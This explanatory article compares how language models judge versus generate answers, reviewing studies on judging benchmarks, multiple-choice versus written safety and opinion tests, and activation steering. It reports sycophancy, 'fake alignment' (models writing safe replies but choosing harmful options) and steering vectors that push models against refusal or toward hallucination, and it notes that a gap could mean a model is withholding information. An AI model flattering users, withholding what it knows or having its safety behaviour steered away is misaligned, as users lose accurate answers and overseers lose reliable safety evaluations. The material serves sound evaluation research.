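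The failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them. The researchers call such failures "potemkins", after the fake villages, because a person who can define a concept can normally use it. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

That case suggests that judging is easier than writing, while the failure rates suggest the reverse. But the researchers doubled the error rate for recognising examples, so that guessing would count as a failure rate of 1, and left the other two rates as they were. The models therefore recognised examples with a raw accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 60% for writing them:

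$$\text{raw gap} = 0.725 - 0.60 = +0.125 \qquad \text{corrected gap} = 0.45 - 0.60 = -0.15$$

On raw accuracy, six of the seven models were better at recognising examples than at writing them, but after the correction all seven were better at writing them.

Neither figure isolates the gap, because the models judged examples that people had written or collected, including Reddit posts labelled by behavioural scientists. These may have been harder to classify than the models' own examples. The study is better evidence that a model can define a concept correctly and still use it incorrectly, though it tested models that developers have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

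### How the wrong answers change the gap

The difficulty of a choice depends on the wrong answers. If the options for "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" are George Eliot, 1969, Lake Geneva and photosynthesis, a model can choose correctly by picking the only person. A model that scores 97% on such questions but writes the right answer to 60% of them has a corrected judging score of 0.96 and a gap of 36 points. If the wrong options were instead similar to the right one, such as Dickens, Gaskell and Trollope for this question, and accuracy fell to 70%, the corrected score would be 0.6 and the gap would disappear, even though the model hadn't changed.

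Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, produced this effect on purpose. They replaced models' wrong answers to trivia questions in TriviaQA with correct answers to other questions. The models' judging scores then rose far above their answering scores. Judging also improved on GSM8K when the researchers multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100.

Harder wrong answers can have an equally large effect in the other direction. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were off-topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. An evaluator could therefore report a positive or a negative gap for the same model on the same articles, depending on which wrong summaries they used.

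#### A gap relative to people

*The Generative AI Paradox* is often the source for the claim that models write better than they understand. Its hypothesis is narrower than that. It compares models with people who write equally well, and predicts that the people will be better at understanding. If $g$ is performance at generating and $u$ is performance at understanding, the hypothesis for a task $t$ is

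$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a reasonably large margin. A model can satisfy this and still be better at judging than at writing. For example, if a model scores 85% at writing and 90% at judging, and people score 80% and 97%, the model's own gap is +5 points but the paradox holds. This happened with images. The image models were more accurate at choosing a picture to match a description than at producing one, but people were better still at choosing.

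In the language tests, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed people at writing answers but not at choosing them on 10 of 13 datasets, and both models did so on 7. These results describe how 2023 models differed from people, which $J - G$ can't measure.

### Choosing among the model's own answers

The main experiment by Jiang and colleagues avoided easy distractors by using only answers that the model had written itself. The model answered each question several times, and the researchers took one answer at random as its generation score. They then showed the model all its answers and asked it to choose the best one. The gap is the difference between the two average scores:

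$$\text{DG-Diff} = S_{\text{disc}} - S_{\text{gen}}$$

This design needs no separate correction for guessing, because a model that chose at random would score $S_{\text{gen}}$ on average, giving a gap of 0.

In 54 of 56 comparisons, choosing an answer was not significantly better than taking one at random. The tests covered mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, with models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. Both exceptions were on TriviaQA, where choosing raised the score of Llama 2 70B from 53.2% to 56.4% and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 67.1% to 69.2%.

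The smallest Llama 2 model's score on TriviaQA instead fell from 37.1% to 20.2% when it chose among candidate answers. Random choice would have kept the score near 37%, so something must have steered the model towards wrong answers. It may have favoured a position in the list, or it may have given replies that the software couldn't read and therefore scored as the worst candidate.

#### How much room there was for improvement

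A small gap can also mean that the model had few real choices to make. Imagine 100 questions with four answers each:

| The model's four answers | Questions | Right if it picks at random | Right if it picks perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Two right, two wrong | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| All wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 70 |

Only the 30 questions in the middle row test the model's judgement. If it picks a right answer on 18 of them, its total rises from 55 to 58, a gap of 3 points out of a possible 15. An evaluator should report both the gap and its maximum, or give the result for the mixed questions alone.

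Strong models had little room to improve, which limits what we can learn from their results. GPT-4 Turbo scored 93.6% on GSM8K when generating answers and 94.3% when choosing among them, and even perfect choices could have added at most 6.4 points. The true limit was probably lower, because some questions would have had no right answer among the candidates. The stronger models tended to have slightly positive gaps, but most were too small to be significant.

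#### Comparing results item by item

Jiang and colleagues tested significance on the tasks with right-or-wrong marks by looking at the questions where the two scores differed. Let $b$ be the number of questions that the model got right only when choosing, and $c$ the number it got right only when generating. The usual large-sample form of this test, McNemar's test, uses

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

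With 1,000 questions, $b = 60$ and $c = 40$ give a gap of 2 points and a $z$ of 2.0. A difference this large in favour of choosing would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If $b = 260$ and $c = 240$, the gap is still 2 points, but $z$ is only 0.9 and a difference this large would occur by chance about 19% of the time. You can't tell these cases apart from the totals alone.

The differences were consistently small, so these older models probably couldn't have improved much by choosing among their own answers. But the non-significant results aren't evidence that the gap is exactly zero, particularly for the instruction-following test, which had only 160 items.

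### When most of the answers are wrong

More recent evidence appears to show a large positive gap. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange. These had no reference answers, so the researchers tested models as judges on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark with known answers. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. Judging accuracy rose faster than answering accuracy across models of increasing ability.

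Most answers to difficult questions are wrong, so a judge that rejects many answers can get an inflated score. The published results for one set of 500 answers imply that 65 were right. Rejecting every answer would therefore have scored 87%, higher than any judge in the comparison. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of right answers a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

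| Judge | Raw accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 87.0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 24.0% | 96.9% | 13% | 55% |
| o3, simple prompt | 58.1% | 78.5% | 55% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, repeated checks | 85.4% | 24.6% | 94% | 60% |

From o3-mini to o3, raw accuracy rose by 34 points and balanced accuracy by 12. o3 was the better judge, but much of the rise in raw accuracy came from rejecting more answers. Correcting for guessing converts o3's balanced accuracy of 67% to a score of about 0.34. That would still be higher than its answering score of 0.20, but by about 14 points rather than the 45 points between 65% and 20%.

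The strictest judge in the table has a lower balanced accuracy than o3 with a simple prompt, but it may still suit Nie and colleagues' aim of saving human reviewers from reading bad answers. Of the answers this judge accepted, 40% were right, compared with 13% of the whole set. A similar set of checks still let through many mistakes on the unsolved questions. People checked accepted answers to 91 of these questions and confirmed only 10.

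The gap also depends on which model wrote the answers. With simple prompts, the models overrated their own answers and those of models from the same developer, so a gap measured on other models' answers may overstate how well a model can catch its own mistakes. A model that answers better also doesn't always judge better. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but was the weaker judge when given a simple prompt.

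### Agreement with the model's own output

Some studies do without reference answers and measure how often a model endorses what it wrote. This is cheap because nobody has to mark the answers, but a model can endorse its own mistakes. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 36 | 4 | 40 |
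| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The model accepts 93% of its own answers. Only 61 of its 100 judgements are correct, because it accepts 36 of its 40 wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy is 52.5%, or 0.05 after the correction for guessing, so it barely distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. An evaluator who saw only the 93% might rely on the model to check its own answers.

Disagreement is more informative, because when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the judgement must be wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then classify it in a separate conversation. The answer and the classification conflicted about 11% of the time overall, which the researchers doubled to get an "incoherence" score of 0.22. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. A low score means that a model applies a concept consistently,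 though not necessarily correctly.

#### The consistency dilemma

Mancoridis and Hitzig extended this approach to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They used twelve tests and collected 3,951 results. In one test, the model edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then tries to solve the edited question. In others, it writes an explanation or an example meant to have a certain property, then judges whether it does.

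Average agreement, corrected for guessing, ranged from −0.08 to 0.91 across tests. The lowest figure came from a test in which models had to write a deliberately incomplete explanation and then classify it as incomplete. Some of these failures may be correct judgements, because the test counts a model as inconsistent if it accidentally writes a complete explanation and then classifies it as complete.

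The correction for guessing removes the effect of random guesses, but not of a habit of saying "yes". In ten of the twelve tests, "yes" counts as agreement, so a model that always said "yes" would get a perfect 1 on those ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating this habit from real consistency needs more work. Asking half the questions in reverse, so that "no" is the consistent reply, would help.

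The researchers then compared the models' consistency with how often they repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models tended to repeat more of them, even after allowing for their scores on a medical benchmark. In the fitted statistical model, a rise of 0.2 in consistency goes with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The researchers call this the "consistency dilemma", because developers want consistent models but the more consistent ones seem more prone to these errors.

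This evidence is fairly weak because it covers only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept ($p = 0.66$). The link also became much weaker without the test on incomplete explanations. A tendency to approve whatever is in the prompt could explain part of the link, since it would raise the agreement score without making a model safer. The results support the more modest conclusion that agreement is a poor substitute for checking whether answers are right.

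### Correlating the scores for writing and judging

A yes-or-no measure of agreement covers only the answers a model actually writes and ignores how confident it is. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, instead compare two scores for every candidate answer, including ones the model would rarely write. The generator score is based on the probability $p$ of the answer's first token after the question. The validator score compares "Yes" with "No" after a prompt that asks whether the answer is correct:

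$$l_G = \log \frac{p}{1 - p} \qquad\qquad l_V = \log \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}$$

The researchers measure the correlation between the two scores, which don't need to be equal. For example, an answer with a generator probability of 0.02 has an $l_G$ of −3.9, and if "Yes" has a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, its $l_V$ is 2.2.

Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, shows how the two scores can disagree. It answered that a poodle is a mammal but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". It also gave "fruit" the highest probability as the category for olives, then answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The correlation between the scores was 0.76 across all such word pairs, but only 0.55 among the correct pairs and 0.45 among the incorrect ones. The overall figure is higher because both scores can separate most correct pairs from incorrect ones, even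 though they order the pairs within each group differently. Evaluators should therefore report the correlation within each group too.

Using the first token can distort the generator score. For example, "United States" and "United Kingdom" get the same score if they begin with the same token.

#### More consistent but less accurate

Rodriguez and colleagues also trained models to rank answers in the same order when judging as when writing. This raised the overall correlation on the word pairs from 0.76 to 0.94 with little loss of accuracy. On TriviaQA, the same training made Gemma-2-2B more consistent but much less accurate.

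| Gemma-2-2B on TriviaQA | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two scores | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Correct answers it accepts | 63.7% | 39.8% |
| Generator's rank score for correct answers | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The rank score is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranking, so it is 1 when the correct answer always comes first. After training, the scores for generating and judging answers agreed more, but largely on wrong answers. The Llama models in the study mostly avoided this loss of accuracy on TriviaQA, so it isn't inevitable. Still, a higher correlation is an improvement only if accuracy holds up.

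#### Correcting for common wording

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, argue that the raw generator score is the wrong score to compare with the judge's. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, so a good judge should accept both. A good writer would still use "heart attack" far more often because it is more common, and comparing raw scores would make this difference look like an inconsistency.

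Their solution starts from an idealised model that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong. Let $p_V(y)$ be its probability that answer $y$ is correct, and let $a(y)$ be how often it would say $y$ if it believed $y$ to be correct. The probability of writing $y$ is then

$$p_G(y) = p_V(y)\, a(y)$$

Now ask the same model for a wrong answer. If it would say $y$ with probability $b(y)$ when it believes $y$ to be wrong, then

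$$p_{G'}(y) = \big(1 - p_V(y)\big)\, b(y)$$

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1 - p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \times \frac{b(y)}{a(y)}$$

If common wordings are equally common in right and wrong answers, $b/a$ is about 1 and drops out. The corrected generator score is $\log p_G(y) - \log p_{G'}(y)$. A version that needs less compute instead subtracts the log-probability of the answer without any question. These invented figures use this version and natural logarithms.

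| Answer | Correct? | Probability after the question | Probability without a question | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heart attack" | Yes | 0.50 | 0.00001 | 10.8 |
| "Stroke" | No | 0.05 | 0.00002 | 7.8 |
| "Myocardial infarction" | Yes | 0.01 | 0.0000002 | 10.8 |

By raw probability, the wrong answer "stroke" beats "myocardial infarction". After the correction, both correct answers score equally and "stroke" comes last.

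The assumption about $b/a$ is hard to test because nobody can measure either quantity directly. It seems doubtful for questions with a single correct answer. A model that treated Sydney as the capital of Australia would always output "Sydney", and one that treated the small city of Bendigo as the capital would always output "Bendigo", so $a$ is 1 for both. A model asked for a wrong capital would output "Sydney" far more often than "Bendigo", so $b$ differs between them. The correction would then penalise "Sydney" for being a common mistake, not for being a common wording. The argument works better for tasks with many possible answers, such as writing an email or a program, and the researchers tested it on such tasks.

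They applied both corrections to existing models before any new training. The table gives the correlation between the generator and validator scores.

| Task | Raw score | Corrected with a request for a wrong answer | Corrected without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Writing Python code | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Naming examples of a category | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

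The corrections raised the correlation in five of the six cases, so some of the apparent inconsistency came from the wording. Rodriguez and colleagues' figures show that the correction needing less compute lowered the correlation for code, although they write that both corrections helped on every task. Both did improve how well the generator ranked right answers above wrong ones on all three tasks.

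The researchers then used the corrected score in a training method called FLORA, which teaches the generator to rank answers in the same order as the validator. On the coding task, FLORA raised Gemma-4-31B's correlation to 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method, without reducing the model's accuracy as a judge. All these results come from ranking fixed sets of answers. The researchers didn't test whether the answer the model would give a user under greedy decoding was more often correct.

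## Comparing multiple-choice and written answers in behaviour tests

If a model gives different multiple-choice and written answers to a factual question, an evaluator can use the answer key to tell which is right. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, a model might pick Canberra from a list but write "Sydney". Many safety tests are instead used to find out what a model will do, such as whether it will help with a crime or flatter a user. In ordinary use, a model mostly does these things by writing text, because users don't usually give it labelled replies to choose from.

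There may also be no reference answer. Two replies to a question about gun laws can both be reasonable, so if the model picks one in the multiple-choice version and writes the other, the evaluator has to decide which format is closer to the situation the claim is about. For a chatbot this is normally the written reply, but for software that has a model choose from a list of actions, it may be the multiple-choice answer.

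### Safe replies and unsafe choices

In *Fake Alignment* (2023), Wang, Teng and colleagues gave 14 chat models the same safety questions in both formats. The questions covered fairness, personal harm, legality, privacy and social ethics, and most hid a harmful request in a scenario or a disguised prompt. In the open version, the model wrote a reply and GPT-4 judged whether it contained anything harmful. In the multiple-choice version, the model had to pick a safe reply over harmful ones the researchers had prepared.

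Some models might do badly on the second version only because they can't handle multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers also prepared 100 science questions from ARC in both formats. The table shows 7 of the 14 models.

| Model | Science, multiple choice | Science, open | Safety, multiple choice | Safety, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90% | 95% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Claude | 89% | 96% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
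| Qwen-14B | 86% | 88% | 69.3% | 98.7% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 66% | 84% | 45.3% | 100% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 65% | 82% | 20.0% | 97.3% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 71% | 66% | 17.3% | 85.3% |
| MOSS-SFT | 52% | 58% | 10.7% | 94.7% |

Every model scored at least 85% on the open-ended safety questions, but their multiple-choice scores on safety ranged from 10.7% to 96%. On the science questions, the average gap between formats was about 5 points. The researchers conclude that the models could answer multiple-choice questions, so the gap on the safety questions must have another cause.

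The science check is weaker than the average suggests. MOSS got only about half of the multiple-choice science questions right, and Vicuna-7B scored 24 points lower on them than on the open ones. The safety test was also stricter, because a model passed an item only if it chose the safe reply in every order of the options, and the paper describes no such rule for the science questions. With two options in two orders, a model that guessed each time would pass 25% of items, and one that always chose A would pass none. MOSS's score of 10.7% may come from a preference for one letter rather than for harmful replies.

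The two safety scores also measure different abilities. A vague reply or a refusal passes the open test because it contains nothing harmful, but the multiple-choice test requires the model to tell a good reply from a bad one, so a model could do well on the first and poorly on the second. GPT-3.5-Turbo may also have had an advantage, since the researchers used it to write safe options.

#### Training on the open questions

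The researchers then trained ChatGLM2 and MOSS further on the open questions, with the text of the safe options as the target answers. Both models rose to 100% on the open version. On the multiple-choice version, ChatGLM2 rose from 17.3% to 29.3% and MOSS fell from 10.7% to 6.7%. The percentages imply a test of 75 questions, so ChatGLM2 got nine more right and MOSS got three fewer.

Wang and colleagues call the pattern "fake alignment" and argue that the models had memorised a style of answering without understanding what makes content safe. A simpler reading is that safety training in one format didn't carry over to another. The training experiment directly supports this reading, because the models learned the exact text of the safe replies and still mostly failed to pick it from a list. It can't show whether the models understood what makes content safe, because a model might understand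 this and still fail to apply it in an unfamiliar format. It also doesn't test whether a model writes things it believes to be false, which the word "fake" might suggest.

The models are several generations old, so their scores have little bearing on current ones. But if a developer trains a model on written refusals and tests it only on written requests, a high score still doesn't show whether the model would make safe choices when other software asks it to select an action.

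### Opinions that depend on the question format

Another difficulty with tests of political opinion is that a model may not pick any of the options. The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". People answer on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of these studies used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four answers.

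When Röttger and colleagues listed the options without requiring the models to choose one, all ten models gave many answers that the test couldn't score. Even the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave a valid answer to only 75.8% of the statements, and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers. The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers and found that 63 argued for both sides and 22 argued for one side, so most addressed the statement but didn't fit the scale. Only 6 were outright refusals.

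Stronger instructions affected the models very differently. Adding "Only answer with the label", or telling the model that the user would otherwise lose their job, got valid answers to at least 80.6% of statements from the GPT-3.5 models and almost none from the GPT-4 models. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. A forced answer therefore partly reflects how a model responds to pressure. If a model would normally give both sides, the side it picks under pressure is weak evidence of a political leaning.

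The researchers also tested the effect of wording by asking two models for their "opinion", "view", "thoughts" and so on, in ten versions with the same meaning. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. Each model's overall position on the political compass moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020, but stayed in the same quarter of the chart.

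Röttger and colleagues report that answers changed again when the models could write freely without seeing any options. In their main illustration, one model takes three different positions across forced choice, optional choice and free text. They recommend testing models as people are likely to use them and making "local rather than global claims" about the models' values.

Differences between formats are harder to interpret when a model's answers are unstable within one format. If a model changes its answer when "opinion" becomes "view", some of its changes between forced choice and free text could also be due to wording. An evaluator needs to measure both kinds of change to separate them.

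#### Which way the format moves the result

Later studies disagree about the direction of the effect. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review several of them in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey choices were close to random once corrected for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural alignment effects were stronger without fixed options, while Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent across the two formats. In a small check for another benchmark, CDEval, five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side.

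These findings may conflict less than they seem. A model could choose almost at random in a survey and still show a cultural leaning in its free text. It could also be consistent on one set of topics but not on another. The studies used different models and questions, so they don't show that any one correction would convert a survey score into a prediction about free text.

One study in the review, STONIC, compared multiple-choice and written answers from the same models. It correlated the values a model expressed in a standard questionnaire with those in its written responses to situations. The median correlation was only 0.04, although this is based on just 14 cases.

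Didenko and colleagues avoided the problem by using one format throughout. They gave 20 models pairs of defensible actions and recorded how often each model chose the action that expressed a given value. Changing the role, topic, language or sampling temperature could move a score by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. A comparison between models can therefore be more reliable than any single model's score. Their results don't show whether the ranking would hold if models wrote their answers instead of choosing between two actions.

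### Steering a model's behaviour

The same problem affects experiments that try to change a model's behaviour from the inside. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds another list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations while the model is running, without retraining it.

In a common method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), researchers take $N$ questions and pair each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They record the activations for both, $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$, and average the differences:

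$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The dose $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative dose should reduce the behaviour. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, and averaged (3, 1) for answers that refuse a request and (1, 2) for answers that comply. Then $v$ would be their difference, (2, −1).

Researchers often test the vector on new questions with two options. If A is the option that shows the behaviour, the effect is the change in the model's preference for A over B:

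$$\Delta m = \log \frac{P_{\text{steered}}(A)}{P_{\text{steered}}(B)} - \log \frac{P_{\text{unsteered}}(A)}{P_{\text{unsteered}}(B)}$$

A $\Delta m$ of 3.3 multiplies the odds of A by about 27. If the unsteered model gives A and B equal probability, the steered model chooses A about 96% of the time. This is a large effect, but the test only measures a choice between two letters.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, gave an early example of a multiple-choice result that didn't hold for a written answer. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more corrigible, meaning more willing to let people change it, and asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. With two options in the prompt, it chose "Yes, I authorize this change". When the prompt had no options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without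 proper authorisation. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the two formats disagree.

#### Published vectors in open text

Gao, Peng and colleagues made a larger comparison in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026). They steered the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat with published CAA vectors for hallucination (making things up or accepting a false premise), refusal, and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). Three judge models rated 918 written replies from 0 to 10 for the relevant behaviour, and the researchers used the middle rating.

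Averaged over the two models, steering raised the open-text rating by 1.60 points for hallucination and 1.11 for sycophancy. For refusal, the rating changed by −0.13 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.18), so there was no sign of an increase. The multiple-choice and open-text results matched poorly when each model was considered separately.

| Behaviour | Letters, 7B | Open text, 7B | Letters, 13B | Open text, 13B |
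|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +2.82 | +0.29 | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Refusal | +2.80 | −0.36 | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 | +1.74 | −0.66 | +0.49 |

The letter columns give $\Delta m$ and the open-text columns give points on the judges' scale, so only the direction and statistical support are comparable. Refusal moved strongly on the letters in both models and not detectably in the text of either. Sycophancy did the reverse in the 7B model, where an evaluator who looked only at letters would have concluded that the vector didn't work. The increase in hallucination came almost entirely from the 13B model. (The two hallucination figures average 1.51, not the published 1.60, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.)

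The judges seem reliable enough for this purpose. People who didn't know which replies came from a steered model rated 180 replies, and their ratings correlated with the judges' at 0.927. Weak steering probably doesn't explain the refusal result either, because the open-text test used multipliers of up to 2, compared with 1 in the multiple-choice test. But one of the three judges recorded a refusal change of exactly zero, which might mean that the unsteered models were already at one end of the scale on these prompts. If so, the test had little room to detect an increase.

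#### When a vector learns the letter

A steering vector can also raise a multiple-choice score by making one letter more likely, whatever the letter stands for. Gao and colleagues tested this with new vectors for four other models. They built the vectors from questions about social norms, in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then gave the letters new meanings without changing the vectors. A vector that represented the idea of "expected" should then favour whichever letter stood for it.

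With the original meanings, steering moved the score by 4.63. Under the five other arrangements, steering still pushed the model towards the original letters by 3.00 to 4.13, but its push towards the intended meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. In two of the five, steering moved the model away from the intended meaning, although a test that kept the original letters would have shown a clear success.

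The result varied by task and model. On another set of social judgements, the vectors mostly followed the meaning. Building a vector from all six arrangements also helped, reducing the effect under the original letters from 4.62 to 1.26 and raising it from 2.85 to 3.91 when the model had to complete the answer with the label itself, such as "expected".

This fault doesn't explain the refusal result for the published vectors. When the researchers swapped A and B, the effects for refusal and hallucination stayed at 94% to 110% of their original size. The refusal vector made the model favour the refusing option under either letter, but didn't make it refuse more in its written replies. Swapping letters is therefore a necessary check, but it can't replace a test of written replies.

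#### A second test with new vectors

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built new CAA vectors for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B Chat. Raj limited the steering strength so that it would lower accuracy by no more than 3 points on any of three standard benchmarks. A judge model then rated, from 0 to 4, the replies to 24 open prompts per behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
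|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. It could reduce refusal but not increase it, even though the unsteered average of 2.62 left room for a rise. The similar result in the earlier test is therefore less likely to have occurred only because scores had little room to rise. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered, which fits the weak effect that Gao and colleagues found in their 7B model.

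The hallucination vectors did work on other two-option questions. On 150 items from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, they had the intended effect in seven of eight combinations of model and direction. The vectors therefore carried over better to new subjects in the same format than to open text, though the two tests also used different prompts and scoring.

Multiple-choice tests also can't show when a model fails to stop writing. Llama 3.1 kept writing past a limit of 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steered against refusal and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj left these prompts out for that model before the judge rated anything, so the averages above don't include these failures. Nobody checked the judge's ratings against people's, so the small differences for refusal and hallucination need particular caution.

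#### Evidence that the formats agree

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, reached the more favourable conclusion that multiple-choice and open questions led to broadly the same choice of steering method. They compared four ways of calculating a steering vector on seven behaviours, using a 7B Llama chat model. CAA gave the best results for all seven on multiple-choice questions. On open questions, it came first for four and second for the other three.

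Im and Li did not test whether a vector that changes a model's multiple-choice answers also changes its written ones, because they calculated new vectors from written answers for the open questions. In their results, a method can have a large effect on choices and a small one on text. With CAA, the model chose the refusing option 90% of the time when steered towards refusal and 20% when steered against it. In open text, the two directions differed by 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Steering strength differed between formats, which could explain part of this contrast. Multiple-choice questions may still be a reasonable way to narrow down a list of methods before testing the best ones on written replies.

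### How to compare the two formats

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model corrects users who state something false. The evaluator presents each of 200 false claims in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the model chooses between a reply that corrects the user and one that agrees. In the written format, it gets no options and writes its own reply. The model version, system prompt and strength of any steering stay the same. The evaluator also tests both orders of the two replies and a second wording of each open prompt.

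The two formats need separate scoring. A program can record the choices, while people or a validated judge model label the written replies blind. The labels should include "avoids the question" and "never finishes" as well as "corrects" and "agrees", because forcing every reply into two categories would recreate the problem with the Political Compass. Sampling several replies per prompt also helps, because a single reply can miss an equally likely alternative. When Pres and colleagues steered a model towards short-term rewards, its two most likely next tokens, one patient and one impatient, each had a probability of 0.39.

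Here is an invented result, with one main reply per prompt:

| | Written reply corrects the user | Written reply doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the correction | 112 | 68 | 180 |
| Chooses agreement | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The model chooses the correction 90% of the time in multiple choice but writes one only 60% of the time in open answers, and its results differ between the two formats on 76 of the 200 items (38%). If rewording the open prompts changes the label on only 20 items, wording alone is unlikely to explain those 76 differences. If it changes 70, the evaluator has mostly measured how unstable the model's answers are and can't conclude much about the formats.

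The report should give both figures and limit each claim to the format tested. It can say that the model "chose to correct false claims in 90% of two-option items", but not that it "corrects false claims 90% of the time", because in this test the model wrote a correction in only 60% of its replies.

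## Deciding when a gap is a sign of trouble

The model in the invented test of 200 false claims could often recognise a better reply than the one it wrote. This gap may be harmless, as when a person recognises a name in a list after failing to recall it. It may also mean that the model is withholding information, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on its answers. Either cause can produce a gap of the same size, so the evaluator has to find out where the gap appears and what changes it.

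### Ordinary reasons for a gap

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this difference a computational gap and distinguish it from aesthetic and factual gaps. In an aesthetic gap, a model prefers better writing than it can produce, much as a reader can recognise a great novel without being able to write one. In a factual gap, a model recognises a fact that it can't recall. Recognising a fact may be easier because the model only has to choose between "yes" and "no".

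#### How training opens a factual gap

To see how factual gaps arise, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as that the drug Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. During training, they repeatedly asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a proposed cure was right.

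The models consistently learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. This gap tended to close with more training, though it never did for Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models. Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so a developer can't detect the gap from the loss alone.

When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level, especially in larger models. A gap can therefore come from partial forgetting as well as partial learning.

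In a third experiment, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence, as if a different drug now cured the disease. After this training, the models wrote the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked whether each answer was right, the models accepted both. The paper calls this a "multi-verse" state. The result isn't very surprising, because no training sentence stated that the old answer had become wrong.

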